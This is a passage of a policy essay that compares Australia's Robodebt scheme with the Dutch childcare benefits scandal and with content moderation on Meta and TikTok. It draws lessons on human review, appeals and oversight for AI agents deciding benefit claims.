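From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to demand that people repay welfare benefits. A pair of test claims could have exposed the error behind it. Suppose two people each earn 26,000 Australian dollars in a year, one steadily and the other by working for six months and then having no job for six months. The law entitled them to different amounts in benefits, but Robodebt treated their earnings as identical.

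During much of the same period, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Robodebt's designers had removed most of the human checks, but Dutch officials handled the files of the families they drove into debt. Comparing the two cases helps show when a human decision would have prevented the harm.

### How averaging turned lawful payments into debts

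Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office knew only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, Robodebt's software spread this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed overpayment.

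Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides her $26,000 by 26 and calculates her income as $1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200.

| Per fortnight | While working | While claiming |
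|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $100 |

The software calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total. The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $5,720, although she owes nothing.

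Such errors do not cancel out across many people, because people claim benefits when their earnings are low, so their average over the year tends to be higher than what they earned while claiming. Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. If the woman had claimed while she was working and reported $1,000 a fortnight instead of $2,000, the average would have matched her false report.

Deanna Amato, who later challenged the scheme in court, was in almost the same position as the woman in the example. According to Austaxpolicy, she had worked full-time for half the financial year and then become a student, but the department averaged her earnings over the whole year. Uneven earnings were common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official figures from 2014 showing that pay varied between pay periods for about 53% of casual workers.

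Robodebt therefore failed the tracking condition, and anyone could have tested this. Moving a person's earnings from one half of the year to the other changes the benefits the law allows them, but not their average earnings.

### Legal advice before launch

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that Social Services lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. According to policy advice from the same time, debts calculated by averaging might also be wrong.

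In February 2015, ministers received a paper stating that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the plan further. By 3 March, a draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The draft avoided the legal question by leaving out averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

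The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff during work on the 2015 proposal, and in 2017 the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, partly because courts could not use some of their key admissions.

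Most of Cabinet could not have known from the proposal that it was approving averaging, so defenders of policy-level direction could fairly say that informed people did not choose Robodebt. But concealment explains the scheme's start better than its survival, because by early 2017 newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts and ministers chose to defend the scheme.

### Replacing staff checks with letters

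The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

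Robodebt's designers planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate. They made the work feasible by treating the tax figure as sufficient evidence unless the person disproved it, and by moving nearly everything online. From September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

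This moved the burden of proof to the recipients. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

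Many people never responded. The department wrote to the addresses in its records, but some recipients had stopped claiming years before and had moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 12,000 of every 20,000 letters sent each week would go unanswered, and when a person didn't respond, the software averaged their income.

Some people who replied online still received a debt because they confirmed their annual income total, which was correct, and the software then averaged it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could hardly identify the mistake.

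Staff who noticed a problem could not always stop it. A welfare rights service told a Senate committee about a client with a brain injury whose repayments should have stopped during a tribunal review. According to the committee's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw (2022), the agency confirmed that her record showed this, but its employees could not override the automated process.

### Warnings that changed one case at a time

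Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services in early 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had already written to the minister about averaging, the penalty and the difficulty of finding old payslips. The department made some changes to the online system but kept averaging.

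When the Ombudsman investigated, Social Services officials told him that the department had changed its plan after the 2014 legal advice to let people correct the tax data, but the plan had always allowed this. In April 2017, he reported many technical faults but accepted that the rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. His outside review was little help because the department controlled what he learned.

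The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts that Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that debts based on automated averaging were unlawful. Other members reached similar conclusions. The department recalculated the debts of the people who had won, but it neither appealed the rulings nor stopped averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone with the same problem had won.

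In August 2018, outside solicitors told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging. The department never had them finish the opinion and did not act on it.

Two court cases forced a change. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which avoided a ruling on averaging. But the government's lawyers asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and he confirmed in September that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The government settled Amato's case, agreeing to a Federal Court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged tax data.

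Huq's worry that correcting individual cases delays repair of the system fits Robodebt well. For more than two and a half years, the department corrected individual cases instead of changing the rule. But individual claimants also brought the scheme to an end, after Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the department's own lawyers had all failed to stop it.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

The Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. That averages almost $2,000 for each person who paid. In May 2020, the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts.

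Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action on the day the minister announced the change. The court approved a first settlement of $112 million in June 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two former recipients sought to reopen the settlement so they could sue for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

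On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People whose money the government unlawfully took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750, and others can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer and requires evidence but may pay much more. Relatives can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result of a death that a Robodebt contributed to.

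About 125,000 people will share the compensation, and payments are due to start before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The court expected the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individual ones by the end of July 2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.7 billion that the whole package was supposed to save.

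### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, covering up to 96% for those on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so some parents always have to return money. From 2011, the government enforced the rules much more harshly because it feared fraud, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. The tax authorities could demand all the money back if a signature was missing or parents had not paid their full share of the bill.

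Suppose a low-income mother has childcare costs of €20,000 a year. The government pays €19,200 and she is supposed to pay the other €800, but she pays only €700. If officials recalculated her benefit on the €19,900 that the childcare centre received, she would be entitled to €19,104 and would owe €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes the full €19,200, or 200 times as much. A high-income family with the same bill and shortfall would owe about €6,660, so the rule hurt poor families most even before any algorithm was involved.

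Another rule made the debts harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they automatically assumed that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and she lost the right to pay in instalments. The authorities adopted the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. At the housing agency, a large recovery goes to a caseworker for closer attention, but the Dutch threshold let officials reach the most serious conclusion without checking.

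The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of looking for fraud. According to Amnesty, this encouraged them to take as much as they could, whether or not the accusations were correct.

### Officials who did not know why a file was flagged

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a "risk classification model", which scored applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The model could adjust itself as it received new data. An application with a high score went to an official for investigation, and the authorities suspended the family's payments in the meantime.

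The model used Dutch citizenship as an input. Other things being equal, it gave foreign applicants a higher risk score, although foreign parents living legally in the Netherlands could also qualify for the benefit. Amnesty calls this racial profiling. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authorities' use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined them €2.75 million in 2021.

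The officials who investigated these files could not see what had produced a score. An official might have discounted a file flagged mainly for a foreign passport, but she knew only that the model had rated it as risky. Since small mistakes were common and were treated so severely under the rule, she might well find one when she checked the file, and this would appear to confirm the score.

Parents were even less informed. Officials asked them for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing or wrong. The parents also had no way to know that nationality had played a part.

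Amnesty describes the model as a small part of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families. Better software would not have protected parents who came under suspicion this way.

### Warnings and courts in the Netherlands

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, concluded in a memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies had also warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.

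Courts usually applied the same rule to parents who appealed. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not show that they had paid all their costs. It did not accept until October 2019 that officials could limit the repayment in proportion to the mistake. It later acknowledged that it had kept its strict reading for too long.

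These rulings are strong evidence against relying on a human hearing to correct a bad policy. The judges were independent and had time to read a file and the power to change the result, but they believed the law left them no choice, so a family could get a hearing and still lose everything. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members decided case after case correctly, but the department kept their decisions from affecting anyone else.

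A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It criticised the tax authorities and ministers, but also the legislators who made the law and the judges who applied it. The Cabinet resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry looked at anti-fraud policy across the welfare system. Its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, published in February 2024, concluded that parliament, government and the courts had all failed people, and that a similar scandal could happen again.

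### Compensation at the same volume

By mid-2021, 42,000 Dutch parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. The government had chosen this fixed amount to help people quickly. But in June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). At €30,000 each, these payments would total at least €600 million. The ministry will not ask for the money back. NRC's sources also described years of internal warnings that senior officials and politicians had ignored.

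Officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report. Most of the remaining work is extra compensation for parents whose losses exceeded what they had already received.

These parents can list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which then sets an amount. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), parents can get an offer through the website within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long, but four in five choose SGH. Perhaps many want the hearing they never had. Moinat (2026), a member of parliament, asked the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* about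 reports that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims.

SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Over 15 months, the current rate would cover 4,500 families and the required rate about 10,000. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister responsible for speeding up the process. In October 2026, the government also sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for the support that local councils give parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

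Both governments faced the choice between rules and individual decisions again when they tried to compensate the victims. Fixed payments reached people quickly but sometimes went to the wrong people, while careful assessment created a queue. Mistakes in a compensation scheme do less harm than mistaken debts, so a generous rule for compensation is easier to defend than the earlier harsh rule for debts. Australia's settlement has the further advantage of keeping the fixed sums small and letting people with larger losses ask for an assessment.

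### What reviewing each case would have changed

An Australian compliance officer using the old procedure would probably have caught most averaging errors. The officer would have phoned Amato, learned that she had stopped working halfway through the year and checked with her employer. But the department did not have the staff to pursue hundreds of thousands of people this way, so requiring a human decision would have protected most of them mainly by limiting how many people the department could accuse.

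Having staff handle the cases without restoring the old procedure would have achieved much less. The department in effect tried this in 2015, when it ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme. Staff handled the cases, but they still relied on the tax figure if the recipient did not respond. An official who follows that rule takes longer than the software but produces the same wrong debt.

In the Netherlands, people already investigated the flagged files. Telling them why the model had flagged a family might have exposed the use of nationality sooner. Choosing families at random would have spread the investigations more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents. But neither change would have helped the mother who had paid €700 instead of €800. Her official would have found a real shortfall and correctly applied the rule as the courts then understood it. The official needed the power to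 ask her to repay €96 instead of €19,200.

The two cases support the claim that human review helps when the reviewer can find facts that the system lacks and has the authority to act on them. This is narrower than the claim that a person must decide. Australian officers could once find such facts, but Robodebt took most of this work away from them. Dutch officials could find them but lacked the authority to act on them, or believed they lacked it.

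### Automation, policy or ignored warnings

The main fault in both scandals lay in the policy. A clerk could have averaged Amato's income by hand and reached the same wrong answer, and human officials applied the harmful Dutch rule. The Australian policy was unlawful from the beginning. The legality of the Dutch policy is less clear because the highest court approved the strict reading for years before reversing its position, but the use of nationality was unlawful in any case.

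Automation was still partly to blame. Robodebt's savings depended on having few staff, and contacting employers had kept the older reviews accurate. Without software, the department would have had to either check properly or pursue far fewer people. Automation made it affordable to pursue nearly everyone without checking. The Dutch model had a smaller role because it mainly influenced which families officials investigated, and had less effect on what happened to them afterwards.

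The harm lasted so long because those in charge ignored warnings. In both countries, someone inside or close to the administration had identified the central problem by March 2017, but the practice continued until late 2019. Taylor, Carney and Palmen could see what was wrong because they had decided cases, but none of them could change the policy. Keeping people in contact with cases does an organisation little good if its managers can disregard what those people learn.

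Bad intentions complicate the comparison, because Australian officials hid the legal problem and the Dutch authorities had a financial reason to find fraud. A well-run agency with sound legal advice would be less likely to adopt either policy. But nobody at the Council of State stood to gain from the strict reading, so good faith was not enough to prevent the harm.

### What carries over to AI agents

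Robodebt performed fixed arithmetic in a fixed order, and the Dutch model scored files for officials to investigate, so neither was an AI agent. An agent could have read Amato's payslips, written to her employer and noticed that her job had ended midway through the year. Because this would cost little, the financial argument for averaging is weaker when agents are available. Agents might also have pointed out that the instruction conflicted with the law, but the department had ignored its lawyers and might have ignored them as well.

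Volume is a bigger problem with agents. Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week overwhelmed the department's staff, and the housing agency's agents decide 20,000 claims in four hours of reviewer time. The agency should therefore raise its volume in stages. The Australian department went from about 1,000 people in the last part of a limited release to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its pilot.

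The agency should also never let its agents treat silence as proof. If the claimant whose sister lent her the rent does not answer a letter about repaying $700, she may have moved or be ill. The agents could try to reach her in other ways or ask her bank for more information, and a person could decide whether the remaining evidence is strong enough to demand the money.

Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would apply to agents with little change. It proposed that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. It also recommended a public body with the power to audit such systems, and a way to alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings. When a claimant wins an appeal about a family loan, for example, the housing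 agency would need someone to decide whether the agents should reopen every similar refusal.

A Dutch state commission on discrimination has recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until the government has safeguards in place, according to NL Times. An AI agent could at least give an official its reasons for flagging a family, which the Dutch model did not do. The agency could check that explanation by rerunning the file with a different nationality.

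This kind of test could have exposed both Robodebt's averaging and the Dutch model's use of nationality before either harmed anyone. It would not have exposed the all-or-nothing rule, because a system that demanded €19,200 over a €100 shortfall would have been applying the rule as written. Someone with the power to change the rule would have had to look at that result and recognise that it was wrong.

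## Content moderation as a precedent

Social media companies have used policies to direct moderation decisions for years, at volumes far above any benefits agency's. TikTok removed about 204.5 million videos between July and September 2025, or 2.2 million a day, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Automated systems found and took down 91% of them. The removals were about 0.7% of uploads, so TikTok left up roughly 29 billion videos, and human moderators could have reviewed very few of those.

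### One photograph on Facebook

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer who posted an artistic nude on Facebook. Both nipples were blurred, as the rules required, but Facebook removed the picture.

Facebook's owner, Meta, publishes Community Standards that tell users what they may post. Its reviewers also follow more detailed internal guidance, because the public rules cannot cover every detail, such as how heavily a nude image is blurred.

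Software called a classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Suppose Meta automatically removes posts that score 95% or more, sends those between 70% and 95% to a reviewer, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. Meta would then remove the photographer's picture without anyone looking at it if it scored 96%, but at 94% a reviewer would see it and might notice the blurring.

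Meta tells users when it removes their posts, and they can usually appeal within the company. In December 2025, the photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. The centre disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the picture for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

Meta could also have found the mistake without a complaint. Meta says it samples the content it has acted on to estimate its precision, the share of those actions that were correct. Meta might learn from a sample that the classifier often misjudges blurred nudes, whereas the photographer's dispute restored one picture.

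### Douek's objection to judging post by post

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks regulators pay too much attention to disputes like the photographer's. They imagine moderation as an online court that applies rules to one post after another, so they try to make platforms accountable by giving users court-like review. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the most important decisions happen "upstream of any individual case".

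Meta makes policy decisions when it sets a threshold for removing posts, allocates reviewers to a language, or shows posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. It doesn't notify users of these decisions. The outcome for a single post is poor evidence of whether a decision was sensible, because even a well-chosen threshold will remove some innocent posts, and most posts will be handled correctly under a bad one.

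Douek therefore wants regulators to learn more from administrative law, which governs how public agencies work, than from the courtroom, according to a review of her argument on Jotwell. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and government relations, and requiring platforms to publish moderation plans and report on how they carried them out. Like Huq, she would put more effort into fixing the system than into correcting individual mistakes.

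### Why individual appeals still matter

Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, thinks Douek exaggerates the contrast. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), she replies that labelling some things "systemic" and others not is too simple, because a system includes the individual events within it. An appeal is one way a platform learns what effects its rules have.

Like a benefits claimant, a user may know something the software missed, such as that she quoted a slur to condemn it. To dispute the removal, she needs to be told the specific reasons for it. Notices also give outsiders evidence that the company did not select. When a company measures its own errors, it chooses the sample, the labels and the figures it publishes. Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because the department controlled what the Ombudsman learned.

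Individual disputes can reveal patterns too. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with 70% of them. It also disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and services.

But appeals are a poor way to count errors. TikTok reinstated almost nine million videos in the third quarter of 2025, 4.4% of the number it removed, and its true error rate could be much higher because many people never appeal. By contrast, *Report Appeals* from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists 161 appeals about earlier reports to the company. Automattic approved none and classed 159 as invalid.

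Douek is right that changing the system prevents far more mistakes than restoring posts does. Her approach still needs individual complaints, because without them regulators would have to rely heavily on the company's own account of how the system works.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, combines both approaches. When a platform removes a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons that identifies the rule, the relevant facts and any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

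Platforms must report how many complaints they receive, how long they take to resolve them and how often they reverse their decisions. They must also report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their systems create and pay for independent audits.

Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, doubts that the DSA's many procedures can make the governance of messy human behaviour calculable and predictable. The first years of outside dispute settlement give her some support. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and could consider about 12,400 of them. It reached a decision on the content itself in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

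| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing content | Disagreed with platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Appeals Centre Europe decided another 7,378 cases, 72% of its decisions, for the user by default because the platform did not hand over the content. Most users who won therefore did so without an independent review of their case. Many of them wanted a suspended account back, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried out the decisions.

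The 52% reversal rate for removals does not mean platforms get half of all removals wrong, because people are more likely to dispute a decision that looks mistaken, and the platform may already have corrected the easy cases.

### Correcting policy through a few cases

Meta's Oversight Board tries to use individual cases to improve policy. Meta created and funds the Board, whose members include academics, journalists and people from civil society. The Board chooses a few disputed posts, makes a binding decision on each and recommends changes to the rules behind them. Meta does not have to follow the recommendations, as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* explains.

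The Board receives too many appeals to work as an ordinary appeals court. In 2022, it received almost 1.3 million and published 12 case decisions, about one for every 108,000 appeals. It has since added shorter summary decisions for cases in which Meta reverses its original decision after the Board selects them, but it still reviews a tiny fraction of disputes.

One recommendation can affect far more people than all the Board's rulings on posts. At the Board's suggestion, Meta expanded a program that lets users erase a first, less serious strike against their account by completing a short course on the rules. Users erased more than two million strikes this way, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Nearly half of those who answered a question about the rule they broke said they had not known it.

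The share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta adopts depends on what counts as adoption. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* lists 317 recommendations since 2021 and places 74% in a group that includes recommendations implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 and committed to implementing "or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80%, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

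An appendix to Meta's report on the Oversight Board gives the status of 89 recommendations in the second half of 2025. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49 and classed 17 as long-term, with no further updates on the other two. The Board requires proof that Meta has implemented its recommendations, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

A similar board could help the housing agency if the board could examine any file and see how many other claims raised the same question. Because the agency is public, it would be reasonable to require its director to accept each recommendation or explain to the legislature why not.

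### Meta's change of thresholds

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require more confidence before removing posts. He accepted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for taking down fewer innocent posts, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Meta would also stop scanning for less severe violations and rely more on users to report them.

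Meta justified the change by its error rate. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. At three million removals a day, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 daily mistakes. No appeals body could hear that many cases, but Meta could prevent a large share of the mistakes by changing its settings.

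The company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before removing content. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the US, and by the summer the reduction was more than 75%.

A platform that removes half as many posts, chosen just as carelessly, will make half as many mistakes, so fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean better decisions. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the averages were about 91% and 92%. The share of removals that were wrong had therefore fallen from between 10% and 20% to about 8% or 9%. That is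 a smaller improvement than the US figure suggests, although the two figures cover different areas.

Raising a threshold also leaves up more posts that break the rules. Meta tracks these through prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to violating posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the next quarter, and Meta attributed part of the rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, it was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level at the end of 2024. But Meta had changed how its reviewers labelled the samples in the meantime, and it attributed the latest increase to real-world events, so it is not possible to tell from these figures how much of the rise came from the new thresholds.

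Changing the rules makes the comparison even harder. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta lifted its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property". Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so users could see many more of them while prevalence stayed the same. The Oversight Board responded to the overhaul with 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment.

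The housing agency could mislead itself in the same way. If it cut wrongful refusals by paying more doubtful claims, it would also need to count wrongful payments. If it changed the definition of income, it would have to judge old and new decisions by the same definition before claiming that its agents had improved.

### AI in place of moderators

Meta began using large language models in 2025 to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues. In a test later that year, newer models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than Meta's existing software and human reviewers did. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement and that it would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the AI caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams and made mistakes at a rate more than 60% lower.

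According to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, and the company planned to increase this to 90% by the end of 2026. If the total amount of review stayed the same, human reviewers would do one-fifth as much as in June. Meta intends to keep them for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

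TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers and that some of the work was moving elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok was still replacing moderators in November and that some of the dismissed moderators were contesting the decision.

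Meta's results strongly support using AI on the tasks it tested, but good averages can hide failures in particular places. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that cuts to Meta's safety teams will hurt people in poorer countries most, because past moderation failures there allowed online abuse to turn into persecution offline. Meta answers that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. AI could well improve moderation in languages that had few reviewers, and the best evidence would be error rates for each language. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report these rates for the EU's official languages, but not for Bengali or Sinhala.

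Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes in both jobs, which would make the published figures look better than they should. Meta could check for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the AI's answers. The housing agency should likewise not let its agents grade their own refusals.

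### Human review for prominent users

Some users have always had a better chance of reaching a person. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean the "unearned ability to bypass AI" and receive personal treatment. Ordinary social media users get a quick automated judgement, while governments and celebrities can often get a careful human one.

Under Meta's cross-check programme, if a politician, celebrity or business partner on the company's lists posted something that appeared to break the rules, Meta gave the post extra human review before deciding whether to remove it. The Oversight Board found in December 2022 that this review took more than five days on average, during which the post usually stayed up. Meta argued that the programme prevented mistakes, but the Board thought it served the company's business interests more than its human rights commitments.

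Posts that millions of people will see arguably deserve both faster and more careful review, because wrongly removing one or wrongly leaving it up affects a large audience. That argument does not justify protecting someone because she is a valuable business partner. The Board recommended that Meta give priority to speech that matters for human rights and hide the most harmful posts while reviewers consider them.

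Platforms also respond differently depending on who reports a post. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, describes a test in which platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content that expert organisations reported through special channels. When ordinary users reported illegal content, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess it. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up.

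At the housing agency, claimants with a lawyer or a friend in the legislature might similarly get a caseworker while everyone else gets an AI agent. The agency could prevent some of this by publishing its grounds for human review and recording every exception. It would be fair to move someone up the queue because of an eviction date, but not because a legislator called.

### Why benefits are harder

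Platforms can reverse most wrongful removals by restoring the post, but the delay still does harm. A comment on an election is worth little after the vote, and a suspended account may be someone's main source of income. Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of 65 days to decide, and a family that waited that long for rent money could lose its home. Unlike a removed post, an organisation's money may be impossible to recover once an agent has spent it.

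The same precision also produces more mistakes when a larger share of cases is rejected. Meta removes less than 1% of what people post, so if about one removal in ten is wrong, Meta wrongly removes fewer than one post in 1,000. If the housing agents refuse 1,000 of every 5,000 claims with 90% precision, they wrongly refuse 100 families, or one claimant in 50, not counting the ineligible claims they pay.

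A platform that is unsure about a post can leave it up, and Meta was free to accept more bad posts in order to remove fewer good ones. The housing agency has to pay each claim or withhold the money, and it cannot change who is entitled to help. It could tell its agents to pay when in doubt, but it would then be spending public money based on a balance between wrongful payments and money wrongly withheld that the legislature might not have chosen.

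## What policy-setters stop learning when they no longer decide cases

Case knowledge is what people learn about a policy's effects and gaps by deciding individual cases under it. When Meta uses AI to replace moderators who read posts all day, it loses a source of this knowledge. A benefits agency does too when it replaces its caseworkers.

### What a caseworker finds out

Caseworkers hear facts that forms have no field for. A claimant might write that her rent is $900, then mention on the phone that the landlord also takes $150 a month in cash for heating.

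They also meet situations that the rule's author did not imagine. Suppose the housing agency's rules assume that a child lives at one address. A father whose children stay with him every other week applies, and someone has to decide whether he needs a second bedroom.

Finally, people who decide cases see how a rule affects the people it applies to. For example, they may learn from a cleaner with four employers that a seemingly harmless request for new payslips every month makes her lose a morning's wages collecting them.

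AI agents could gather much of this information by reading the father's letter and phoning the cleaner. But if an agent simply settles the father's claim, the people who write the rules may never learn that the question came up.

### How judges build rules from cases

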